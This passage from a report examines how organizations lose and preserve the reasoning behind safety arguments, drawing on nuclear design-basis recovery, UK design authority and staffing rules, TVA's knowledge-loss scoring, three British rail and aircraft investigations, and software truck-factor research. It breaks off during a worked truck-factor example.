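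Reviewers will find that some documents are lost for good. Imbro reports the survey team's view that utilities need not replace them all, but should replace the essential ones quickly. These include documents that support the limits in a plant's technical specifications, and those that engineers and operators need when something goes wrong, such as lists of electrical loads. A missing calculation can wait if test results already show that the system works. A utility that has lost its calculations for thousands of pipe supports can recalculate a sample, then recalculate each of the others only if somebody wants to change it. At the invented company, the successor would start with the danger point and the allowance for new tools, because the limit depends on both. The reasons for rejecting a harder test could wait until somebody proposed using it.

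A recovered calculation can still be wrong. The survey team found that utilities generally considered it enough that a calculation existed, and did not check its assumptions or method. Because original design errors were so common, a project run this way could preserve many of them. One utility did better by checking the original analysts' assumptions against data from real events, such as a lightning strike that had cut off its outside power supply.

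It also matters who writes the documents. One utility had very good summary documents, but its designers did not seem to use them, because they had not helped write them and did not know what was in them. The team advised utilities to assign their own engineers to the job, since the people who assemble the documents learn why the designers made their choices. This fits Naur's account. A utility that hires contractors may get a complete file, but its own staff may understand little more than before.

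One utility estimated that each summary document required 1,500 staff hours and about $300,000, including checking the plant and replacing important calculations. The utilities were each planning between 18 and 84 documents, so at that rate a project would have cost roughly $5 million to $25 million in the dollars of the time.

### Forsmark

Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, rebuilt its design basis in the 1990s after an accident at Barsebäck, another Swedish plant. In 1992 a safety valve at Barsebäck opened by mistake, and the discharge tore off insulation that clogged strainers in the reactor's cooling system. Barsebäck's safety analysts had considered loose insulation but dismissed it as a threat to cooling. Forsmark's managers found similar problems in their own plant's analysis. The danger was smaller there because Forsmark could flush its strainers more effectively, but the managers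 wondered what else might be wrong.

According to the IAEA, the project's managers wanted a record that explained how the plant worked and why its designers had chosen that design. They also wanted to find mistakes in the safety analysis and pass on what older engineers knew to younger ones at the plant and its vendor.

Forsmark and the vendor began with a trial on the reactor core and fuel. Specialists repeatedly had to leave to work on maintenance shutdowns and upgrades, and reviewers of individual reports often lost sight of the plant as a whole. The main project ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered one safety function at a time, such as emergency cooling. For each function, the vendor wrote a report that started from the requirements for the whole plant and worked down to individual components. Forsmark's technical lead reviewed the first version, and a wider group of plant staff reviewed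 the second. After the two organizations met to discuss the comments, the vendor produced a final version with a list of unresolved problems to be fixed separately.

At the meetings, plant staff could question people who knew the design, which they could not have done with a finished report. But some of the difficulties from the trial persisted in the main project. The IAEA says staff have begun to use the documents as intended only in recent years, during work to improve the plant's safety report. So for much of the time since 1999, Forsmark had a written record of the reasons behind its design but did not fully benefit from it.

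### When a complete rebuild costs too much

Forsmark's project was large, but its engineers had a functioning plant, an existing safety analysis and the original vendor's help. Other plants were worse off. The IAEA warns that restoring the design basis for every system has almost always been too expensive, and that the plants that needed to do this closed instead. In most of these cases, the regulator had withdrawn the plant's licence because of the lost design basis, which contributed significantly to the decision to close.

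IAEA doesn't name these plants or say how many there were, so the warning is hard to check. It also doesn't say how many would have closed anyway. But it firmly concludes from past projects that any attempt at a complete reconstitution will probably fail. Utilities that tried to do everything abandoned the work or drastically reduced it. IAEA advises restoring the most troublesome safety systems first, then the others as major work on them comes up.

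## How do nuclear operators keep design knowledge as staff change?

Recovering a lost design basis is slow and expensive, so nuclear operators also try to prevent the loss. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that this means passing on design knowledge at the vendor and other design firms as well as at the plant.

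The usual answer is a design authority, a function inside the operating organization that must understand the design and control changes to it. The role comes from *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (IAEA, 2003), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group known as INSAG-19. According to a presentation to INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, INSAG-19 makes the design authority responsible for building up and preserving knowledge of the design, recovering it if it is lost, and approving or rejecting changes.

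In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. Its main guide for inspectors on what to look for in a design authority is *Design Authority Capability* (2025). The guide describes good practice, while the operator's legal duties come from the 36 conditions attached to its site licence.

### What a design authority must know

ONR's minimum list begins with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". The design authority must also know:

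- the research behind the design and the requirements it had to meet
- the limits that resulted, and the calculations that justify them
- how the designers checked their work
- the assumptions they made at every stage
- what operating experience implies for the design

The American utilities that kept only functions and values, without the analysis behind them, would have failed on most of this.

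ONR also expects the design authority to be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, normally with an outside designer's help. This is harder than finding them in an archive, because the engineer has to supply every input and will get stuck at any number whose origin nobody wrote down.

As well as checking records, inspectors ask whether the operator has captured the informal knowledge of key individuals and has succession plans for "singletons", the only people able to do a particular job. ONR also wants contingency plans for losing such people unexpectedly.

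A design authority needs power as well as knowledge. It can reject proposed plant changes and recommend that the operator modify or suspend operations. To avoid a conflict of interest, ONR wants it to be independent of the operations department and to have access to the board. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the utility dropped the steam valves because of operational concerns. A design authority could have rejected that change if someone in it still knew what the valves were for.

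Once a plant is running, ONR thinks the operations department should ordinarily own the safety case, because the people directly responsible for safety should own the argument for it. The design authority must understand the case well enough to see how a change would affect it. Both departments therefore have a reason to know the argument, which should help when someone leaves either one.

### Why the operator must be able to judge outside designers

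Most operators could not design a reactor themselves, so they may assign parts of the plant to "responsible designers", outside organizations with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of those parts. These are often the original vendor and equipment suppliers. The design authority can delegate the detailed work but remains responsible for the design as a whole.

The INCOSE presentation raises the question of how an operator can approve a design it is unlikely to be capable of producing. ONR's answer is that the operator must be an "intelligent customer", which means it must know enough to specify the work, understand the result, and see how the result affects the rest of the plant.

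The replacement control panels, for example, switched to emergency power too slowly. A supplier can fully meet a specification that is incomplete. The customer therefore needed someone who knew that the switching time mattered, though not someone who could design a panel.

ONR wants the contract to require responsible designers to maintain their knowledge and let the design authority inspect it. Designers should not bypass the design authority by dealing directly with plant staff. ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023) adds that the design authority should take part in all the designers' dealings with the regulator, so that the operator develops its own understanding. The operator also needs a plan in case a designer becomes insolvent or is taken over.

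Keeping design knowledge is a lot to ask of some operators. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* notes that some are new, small, or the first in their country. This may be even harder for an operator that bought its plant ready to run, since it had less reason to learn how the designers made their choices. The association recommends that operators of similar plants share their experience and work on design changes together. That should reduce the burden on each operator, although several plants could then depend on the same few specialists.

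### Keeping track of posts and people

The current text of licence condition 36, reproduced in ONR's *LC 36* in April 2026, requires an operator to provide adequate financial and human resources to run the site safely. The operator must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify such changes by their safety significance, and document why each one is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

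To judge a change, the operator needs to know what it is changing from. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes the record it should keep for this purpose. The baseline covers every post or role that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear safety, with the number of people and the skills required. It includes the people who write safety cases and those who independently check them, as well as managers and control-room staff.

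The operator should review the baseline for weak points at least once a year. These include roles that only one person can fill, people with conflicting roles, posts held by contractors, and approaching retirements. If someone will be away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk.

Inspectors also watch for "salami slicing", in which an operator makes a large change through a series of small ones. For example, an operator could cut its safety analysts from ten to six by leaving one post vacant, moving two people to a project and giving another analyst's work to a contractor. Each step might look minor enough to need little justification, so the operator has to assess the steps together.

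The controls are weaker when one employee replaces another. According to ONR's baseline guide, a replacement need not trigger a review under condition 36 if the new person meets the competence criteria for the post and is not a contractor. It is covered instead by condition 12, which requires suitably qualified and experienced staff. ONR's 2026 guide adds that the process for managing organizational change should still identify any wider effects on safety.

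Competence criteria usually describe what a job needs in general, so they can miss facts specific to one safety argument. The successor at the invented company could have been an excellent tester with every qualification the post required and still not have known that the limit included a 10-point allowance. An operator could close this gap by also requiring the new person to be able to explain where each limit comes from.

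### Reviewing the safety case without waiting for a change

Most of these controls start when somebody proposes a change or notices a problem, but licence condition 15 applies even without either. ONR summarizes its first paragraph as a duty to have adequate arrangements for the "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". The operator decides the scope and structure of the review, within ONR's expectations. It then deals with the findings through an approved action plan, which ONR says revalidates the safety case until the next review.

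The design authority contributes its own regular reviews of topics including the plant's performance, its structural integrity and the effectiveness of past modifications. A periodic review can therefore find slow changes that nobody proposed, such as the ageing of equipment, and errors that were in the safety case from the start. Current staff also have to work through their predecessors' reasoning, perhaps while some of those predecessors can still answer questions. But reviewers can miss an assumption that nobody recorded, or accept an old calculation without checking it, as the American utilities often did.

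### Scoring the risk of losing knowledge

Managers also need to decide whose knowledge to capture first. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large American electricity producer, developed a scoring method for this in the early 2000s. Its workforce shrank from 53,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,400 in 2006, and it recruited very few people at entry level. In its nuclear division, about 35% of the workforce retired over six years, and another 35% would be eligible to retire within the next five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006).

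The method gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The attrition factor measures how soon the person is likely to leave, and the position factor measures how hard their knowledge would be to replace. The scales below come from the IAEA's 2017 *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. TVA's scales are almost identical.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: the person's knowledge |
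|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years to train; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year | Critical, with some documentation or a few people elsewhere who share it; 2–4 years to train |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or shared by colleagues on site; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by current procedures; less than a year to train |
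| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common; recruits readily available |

If the total is 20 to 25, managers need to act immediately, with a written plan and due dates. At 16 to 19, they plan how and when to replace the person. At 10 to 15, they look ahead to how they will fill the post. Below 10, they need only recognize what the post does and decide whether it will need a replacement.

Anna, a hypothetical employee at a nuclear plant, looks after the emergency batteries and will retire next year. Some of what she knows is in her notes, and an engineer at another plant shares part of it, but a successor would need about three years to learn the rest. She scores 5 for attrition and 4 for position, which multiply to a total of 20.

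Ben is 38 and is the only person who understands the calculation behind a cooling limit. He has written almost none of it down, and a successor would need four years to learn it, so he scores 5 for position. He has no plans to leave, so he scores 1 for attrition. Multiplying the two scores gives a total of 5.

Anna's manager must act at once, and the first step is usually an interview. *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (Kosilov, 2011) reproduces TVA's questions, which include what employees would tell a replacement if they had only one day left, and what they had learned the hard way. TVA also asked about readings or sounds that seem to indicate a problem but are routine. Such questions may draw out knowledge that Anna could put into words but has never been asked for.

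Her manager then decides what to do about each thing she knows. She could update the record of what the batteries must power, and an engineer could work beside her until she retires. TVA also considered making the knowledge unnecessary, for example by replacing the equipment. The plan names a responsible person and a due date for each action.

However, the plan is already late, because Anna's successor needs three years and Anna will be gone in less than two. This is a weakness of the scale itself. Knowledge with a position factor of 4 takes two to four years to learn, but the total reaches 20 only when the person is due to leave this year or next. Managers have to start training successors while the total is still in the lower bands, when the method requires only a plan.

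Ben's total puts him in the lowest band. If he resigned tomorrow, his score would jump to 25, and his manager might have a month to learn what takes four years. To allow for this, the IAEA advises a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total, which would cover Ben. But if his manager decided that an engineer at another site knew enough to lower Ben's position factor to 4, his total would be 4 and the advice would no longer apply.

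Kosilov gives TVA's scores for 2007, which cover about 11,800 positions. Only 48 had a position factor of 5. Of these, 30 had a total of just 5 because nobody expected the person to leave soon, and only 9 reached 20. Writing plans for all 48 would have been a small job for an organization of that size, so TVA had little reason to wait for a retirement date.

South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant has changed the rules to cover more of these people. In *Knowledge Loss Risk Management*, a 2023 standard from the plant's operator, Eskom, the position factor combines how critical and how unusual the knowledge is, up to a maximum of 4. Anyone who scores 3 or more on it must have an interview and an action plan, however long they expect to stay, so Ben would get both. The standard is slightly unclear on this, because it also makes action optional for anyone with a total of 10 or less, and Ben's total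 at Koeberg would be 4.

The scores also depend on managers' judgement. According to the IAEA, managers tend to give high position factors to their best performers, so it recommends that the management team review the ratings together. An outstanding performer can have a job that several colleagues could also do. Kosilov describes a TVA specialist in structural dynamics who shared most of his expertise with two peers, and a cable specialist who was the only person able to analyse certain failures. Losing the cable specialist is the greater risk, even if the structural dynamics specialist is better at his job.

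### Is there evidence that the controls work?

There is little direct evidence that operators' methods for retaining knowledge work. ONR's guides set out what inspectors should expect, but don't measure whether operators that meet those expectations lose less knowledge. The IAEA writes that its scoring method "has proved its usefulness" at a number of plants, but the measures it proposes mostly count activity, such as interviews held and visits to a database. It gives completing more than 80% of retention plans as an example of success, but an operator could complete all of its plans and still have a successor who can't explain why a limit was set.

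Much of the published support also comes from people involved with the method. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) has a lead author who had worked at TVA for 26 years and a co-author, Kosilov, who presented TVA's results for the IAEA. They could describe the method well, but their assessment of it is less independent.

TVA reported 74% staff turnover in its nuclear group between 1999 and 2009. The group kept operating throughout, with a headcount of roughly 2,700 to 3,100, and brought a sixth reactor into service in 2007. These figures don't show whether scoring employees helped, because TVA was also recruiting and training heavily, and there is no comparison with a similar utility that didn't score its employees. The 2007 scores show where managers thought the risks were, but they don't measure how much knowledge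 TVA kept.

A more useful test would be to give successors a proposed change that breaks an assumption and see whether they notice, or to ask them to reproduce an old calculation without help. Operators could record the results before and after a handover. This would take more effort than counting interviews, but it would measure the abilities a design authority needs.

### Long careers and a strong regulator

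The scoring works best for retirements, which managers can predict years ahead. Resignations, illness and sudden dismissals give much less notice. ONR's contingency plans for singletons and Koeberg's rule both help, because neither depends on predicting when someone will leave. The simplest remedy is to ignore the attrition factor for anyone whose knowledge would be very hard to replace.

The whole system assumes long careers, which is a harder problem. If nobody at an organization stayed longer than two years, everyone would have an attrition factor of 5, and the total would be five times the position factor. The total would still rank people by how hard they were to replace, but it would no longer show whom to deal with first among those with similar knowledge. Shadowing would also work less well, since a successor who needs four years to learn a job might leave after two. Such an organization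 would have to rely more on written reasons and on spreading each piece of knowledge among several people, and would do better to avoid arguments that only a specialist with years of experience can maintain.

British operators also have a regulator that can inspect their arrangements and halt a reorganization, though it cannot prevent engineers from leaving. An organization without such a regulator could still set up a design authority, keep a staffing baseline and schedule reviews, but it would have to avoid cutting them when money was short or a deadline was close. American utilities' voluntary work on design information had mixed results, which suggests this may be difficult.

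## What do railway and aircraft failures show about inherited safety arguments?

The nuclear evidence shows that operators lose the reasons behind their designs, but it rarely includes the history of a single safety argument from the people who wrote it to the day it failed. Accident investigators trace that history more often. This section draws on three British investigations into a software failure on a Welsh railway in 2017, a low-speed collision at London Waterloo in the same year, and the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

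### The Cambrian Coast failure

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales have run without trackside signals since 2011. Computers at a control centre in Machynlleth send each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed by radio, and a screen in the cab shows the driver both.

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains travelled on the Cambrian Coast line without receiving any of its seven temporary speed limits. The limits slowed trains near level crossings so that people had enough warning to cross safely. The driver of the fourth train reported a fault after passing through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. There was no accident. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains what went wrong.

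Signallers entered temporary speed limits into a system called GEST, which sent them to the radio block centre, the computer that communicates with trains. Restarting the radio block centre erased the temporary limits from its memory but not the permanent ones. It restarted itself as a precaution 10 to 12 times a year, when a situation arose that its programmers had not foreseen. GEST then had to send the temporary limits again.

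The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), knew that GEST was not reliable enough to do this unchecked. Railway engineers grade safety functions from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. The speed limits sent to trains had to meet level 4, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but Ansaldo had designed GEST to level 2. Its designers therefore added a human check. After each restart, signallers compared the limits on GEST's screen with a printed list, and let trains run again only if the two matched.

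This check worked only if a fault that stopped the upload did not also affect the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that the upload fails after one restart in 1,000 and the screen wrongly shows success one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, signallers would miss a failed upload once in a million restarts, or once in 100,000 years at ten restarts a year. If a single fault causes both, they would miss one once in 1,000 restarts, or once a century.

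On the Cambrian lines, one part of GEST's software, the Operation thread, sent the speed limits to the radio block centre and passed the centre's response to the screen, so a single fault could disrupt both. When the radio block centre restarted late on 19 October, this thread failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The limits never reached the radio block centre, but the screen still showed them as active, as they had been before the restart. The signallers found that everything matched and let trains run again.

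RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupt, because staff had deleted it and overwritten the logs while trying to restore the service. But RAIB concluded that the design was vulnerable regardless of what had stopped the thread.

### The requirement that nobody wrote

Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the software. The screen had to constantly show the limits held by the radio block centre, and a separate safety requirement was that the two always be consistent. No requirement specified that the data for the screen had to take a different path from the upload. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know about this need. A programmer who read every requirement could reasonably have concluded that one thread would satisfy them all.

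Because there was no such requirement, nobody had a reason to test for independence. Ansaldo's test of the screen did not cover what signallers would see if part of the software failed. GEST raised an alarm if it lost its connection to the screen or the radio block centre, but both connections were still working that night, and nothing monitored the thread between them.

Experience did not expose the problem either. By October 2017 the radio block centre had restarted dozens of times. Those restarts showed that the screen was right when the upload worked, but not that it would reveal a failed upload.

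### A safety case based on an unfinished project

Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line. It planned to use the new version in Wales and on the Paris–Strasbourg high-speed line, and it based much of the Welsh safety case on documents from the French project. Ansaldo argued that the French version met its safety requirements, so it had to justify only the differences. Network Rail, which owns the Welsh line, countersigned a report that contained this argument but omitted the fact that the French design was unfinished.

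The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen an independent assessment of the French version and raised this as a comment in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that the French railway company, SNCF, had not asked for a safety case for GEST alone, and sent SNCF's review of the whole system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the comment before the French system had entered service.

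The French project then moved the temporary limits into memory that survived a restart. Track maintenance staff on the French line entered the limits from a different building, so under the earlier design the signallers would have had to ask them to check the screen after every restart. The project only wanted to avoid this inconvenience, but the change also removed the danger of a failed upload after a restart. Neither Network Rail nor the assessor knew about the change.

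Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, even with the system already in service. It told RAIB that it had not considered this necessary because it believed the signallers were already checking the limits, which was the same belief that had let the fault into the design.

RAIB does not attribute any of this to staff leaving. It chose not to investigate exactly how Ansaldo had overlooked the weakness, because all the organizations involved had since changed their processes. It did find that few records of the original design work remained, so Hitachi's engineers had to reverse-engineer the software to learn how it worked. The missing records are evidence of poor record-keeping but don't show that turnover played a part. The need for independence was probably lost in communication between two offices of the same company during the original project.

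### What changed after the failure

At first, staff at Machynlleth re-entered every limit by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. Later they did a second restart and checked the upload with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the limits.

The permanent fix was the same change the French project had made years earlier. In a letter from the Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, Stewart (2024) reported that the Welsh system had since May 2022 stored temporary limits in memory that survives a restart, and that tests had shown the 2017 failure could no longer happen.

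The railway industry also wrote a standard on what a client must do when it buys safety-critical software. According to Stewart (2023), the standard mostly collects practices that companies should already have been following. It can be expected to help only so much, because designers were already supposed to look for single points of failure under the European standards in force when Ansaldo designed the system. Ricardo, the assessor's successor, told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that somebody has identified and written down the assumptions behind a system's safety. This check addresses the cause more directly, although an assessor can still miss an assumption nobody has thought of.

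### Waterloo and the memory of Clapham

On 12 December 1988, three trains collided near Clapham Junction in London. The crash killed 35 people and injured 484, according to the chief inspector's comments in RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018). Staff on a resignalling project had left a redundant wire loose and uninsulated. It touched other circuitry, and a signal that should have stopped a train showed "proceed" instead.

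A public inquiry led by Anthony Hidden resulted in new rules for designing, installing and testing signalling. For example, someone who did not do the work must count the wires on each terminal and check the number against the drawings.

On 15 August 2017, a passenger train left platform 11 at Waterloo on a green signal and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph, injuring no one. The points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, were halfway between their two positions. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) traced this to wires that nobody had recorded.

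Engineers enlarging a station used a test desk to imitate trackside equipment. After other engineers changed the signalling design, the desk no longer imitated one set of points correctly. A tester probably solved the problem by adding wires, which he expected to be removed with the desk before trains used the points again. The wires stayed in place, and the signalling system reported that the points were correctly set when they were not.

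The rules introduced after Clapham would have prevented this. The tester could have used registered test straps, which are wires that staff count out and back in, or asked the designers for a modification. RAIB found that the tester "did not fully understand the reason for only using registered test straps". The test plan also required staff to lock the points in position, but the tester in charge assumed that another team would do it. That team had instructions to lock only certain other points.

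### What the investigators said about memory

RAIB concluded that some of the lessons of Clapham "are fading from the railway industry's collective memory". It was concerned that staff were forgetting why they had to apply the rules rigorously, as people with personal knowledge of the accident "retire or move away from front line jobs". In the report's summary, RAIB wrote more cautiously that the lessons "may be fading".

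RAIB lists this conclusion separately from the causes of the collision. The underlying factor it identified was that the companies' systems for managing competence had not covered everything these jobs required, including attitudes and depth of understanding. The tester's history was also atypical. He had lost his certificate in 2012 after signing that a test was complete because somebody else had assured him that it would be. He regained it after mentoring, but the mentoring records mention only technical skills.

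The evidence for fading memory is that RAIB found similar failings at Clapham, at Waterloo and at Cardiff, where staff left redundant points unsecured in 2016. RAIB did not test whether people who remembered Clapham followed the rules more carefully than those who did not.

The careers described in the report only partly fit the explanation. Lessons can apparently also fade among people who stay. The tester joined the railway in 2002, 14 years after Clapham, but Network Rail's project engineer had worked in signalling since 1989, and the engineer responsible for the signalling design had done so since 1993. The tester in charge had also held that role since 1993. These three had spent much of their long careers under the rules that followed Clapham, and they still missed mistakes. For instance, the signalling drawings did not show the test desk's wires at 664 terminals, which would have made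 the wire count unreliable, though RAIB says this did not cause the collision.

Unlike the American nuclear utilities, the railway still had its documents, and the rules were in force, but people's sense of why the rules existed had weakened. Tickner (2019), in *Collision at London Waterloo and loss of corporate memory*, quotes RAIB's chief inspector as saying that people comply more naturally when they understand the purpose of a rule and what may happen if they ignore it. RAIB therefore recommended teaching signalling staff how past accidents had shaped current practice. Stewart (2022) recorded all three of RAIB's recommendations as implemented. Transport for London went further on one project, where staff used role play to work through the Waterloo collision and refresh their knowledge of Clapham.

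It is too early to say whether this has worked. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) counts six incidents in which people misapplied the standards and testing processes introduced after Clapham. At least two of them, at Dalwhinnie in 2021 and Wingfield in 2022, happened after the Waterloo report. It also describes the Cambrian failure and warns about losing corporate memory as staff retire or change roles, but this warning is general and not a new finding about what caused the Cambrian failure.

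### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and had no automatic fire suppression.

The danger had built up over decades. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of the official review, design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, says that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm because people had come to regard them as normal.

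The aircraft got its safety case more than 30 years after the first of these flaws. Work on the case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

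The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the work, and few of them knew the safety case existed. When the project team signed off the safety case, 40% of the risks it listed were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the case with "proper skill, care and attention". This cannot be proved, but it is plausible, because anyone who looked carefully at that part of the fuselage should have asked what would happen if fuel leaked there.

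### Why 30 years of flying proved so little

The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption affected how people treated the open risks, because someone who already believes an aircraft is safe will see an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork.

A long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 flights without a fire. Even if the true rate were 3 fires per 10,000 flights, the fleet would have about a 1 in 20 chance of having no fires in that many flights. At 1,000 flights a year, that rate would mean a fire roughly every three years.

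The calculation also assumes that future flights will be like past ones, but the Nimrod's later flights differed from its earlier ones. The Royal Air Force modified the aircraft, flew it much more heavily from the late 1990s, and repeatedly postponed its retirement as it became harder to maintain. Flights made before the 1979 and 1989 changes could not show that those changes were safe.

The Nimrod Review gives lost experience a small role in the accident. It describes a 1998 report by an airworthiness team that drew attention to low staffing and declining experience. But the seven steps to the accident that Haddon-Cave lists include reorganization and budget cuts at the ministry, which distracted people from safety, and not the departure of the original designers. The ministry had hired the original manufacturer to write the safety case, but this did not help. A company may still have its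 name and archive long after the engineers who understood the product have retired.

### Haddon-Cave's remedy

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. Frontline operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing and updating the case. He proposed the name "risk case" to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

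Writing the safety case in-house should help when people leave, because more of those who remain will have worked through the argument themselves. One American nuclear utility learned this when its designers ignored summary documents they had not helped to write. But in-house authors leave too, so the case still has to make sense to people who weren't there when it was written.

The call for brevity is harder to reconcile with the need to record reasons. Haddon-Cave quotes a possible answer from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which is that the safety case can refer to the methods its authors used and indicate where to find the details. A short case then works as long as somebody maintains the material behind it, because a successor who can't follow the references has only the conclusions.

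Haddon-Cave also criticized safety cases for old aircraft that were "elaborate archaeological exercises" in decades-old paperwork. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the case somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. They would start with the hazards and how people use the aircraft today. The IAEA's method for rebuilding a nuclear plant's design basis fits this advice, because it also starts with accidents rather than the files.

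Defenders of safety cases have cited the review in support of the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that the review supports safety cases, provided that people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave largely agrees and calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. This defence is hard to test, because people can always blame an accident on a badly written case. Haddon-Cave's remedy has a similar weakness, since his account contains no evidence that shorter or in-house cases catch more hazards.

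The ministry has adopted only part of Haddon-Cave's advice. *MASSC Issue 3*, the MAA's military aviation manual, keeps the name "safety case" but devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, using Nimrod as its example. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to redefine the safety case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, but in 2024 the ministry's guidance still used nearly the same definition as before. ONR added the review's list of shortcomings to its guide for nuclear inspectors.

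Some of the conditions that preceded the accident remain. In its 2025/26 annual report, the Defence Safety Authority wrote that the armed forces were keeping old equipment in service even longer while "workforce challenges persist".

### Assumptions, copied arguments and memory

The three cases are easy to lump together as failures of organizational memory, but only the Waterloo investigators drew that conclusion.

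| Case | False assumption | What people carried over | What investigators said about lost experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian Coast | The screen would reveal a failed upload | Safety documents from an unfinished French project | Not identified as a factor |
| Waterloo | The extra wires would come out in time; another team would lock the points | A wiring fix from another set of points | Lessons of Clapham were fading as people retired or moved on; listed apart from the causes |
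| Nimrod | Thirty years of flying showed that the aircraft was safe | Confidence from earlier decades, before some of the modifications | Experience was declining in 1998; not one of the seven steps |

Writing the assumption down would have helped most on the Cambrian lines, because engineers could have tested it. After the incident, they reproduced the failure by stopping the Operation thread on a replica of the system. Anyone could have asked for that test before 2011 if the requirements had said that the screen must not depend on the upload. People already knew about the Nimrod assumption, so recording it would have achieved little unless somebody had also been required to justify it given the history of leaks and modifications.

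Copying went wrong when people reused a conclusion where the conditions that made it true did not hold. The Waterloo tester borrowed his fix from another set of points, 1514. Those points were inside the closed part of the station, and somebody had already logged the wiring there for removal before trains returned. Neither was true of the points where the collision happened. The operator of High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel, was more careful. It also used Ansaldo equipment, so after the Cambrian failure it checked what its own system would do in a restart. It found that different equipment stored its speed limits and would retain them. An AI company that reuses one model's safety argument for the next needs to make a similar comparison, and to repeat it if the original argument changes.

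Keeping experienced people longer might have helped at Waterloo, if they had passed on what they had learned from Clapham. It would probably have done less for the other two systems, where the organizations needed somebody who did not already believe the safety argument. Ansaldo still trusted the signallers' check when it decided against changing the memory in Wales, and the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case shared the belief that the aircraft was safe.

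## How much does software suffer when its developers leave?

Accident investigators study cases that went wrong, so they can't say how often an organization loses its experts and carries on without trouble. Software researchers can come closer to measuring this, because most software teams keep their code in a version control system, which records who changed each line and when. From years of commits (recorded sets of changes), a researcher can see when someone stopped contributing, which files they wrote, and what happened to those files afterwards.

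Maintaining code also resembles maintaining a safety argument, because successors have to change something without knowing everything its authors relied on. Naur based his argument about inherited programs on two cases. The later studies cover tens of thousands of projects, but they measure something cruder than how well developers understand the code.

### How to compute a truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure, for example after being hit by a truck, would leave a project in serious trouble. People worried about such losses before the measure existed. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fictitious report of the death of Guido van Rossum, creator of the programming language Python, to the language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was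 that it depended on one man.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, set out a way to compute the number from commits. They first work out who the authors of each file are. Every developer who has changed the file gets a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and A is the number that everyone else made. The weights come from earlier experiments. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

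Suppose Ana created a file and changed it 10 times, and Luis changed it 5 times. Ana scores 5.46 and Luis 3.34. His score is 61% of hers, so only Ana counts as an author. If Luis had made 12 changes, his score would have been 4.49 and hers 5.21, making his 86% of hers, and both would count as authors.

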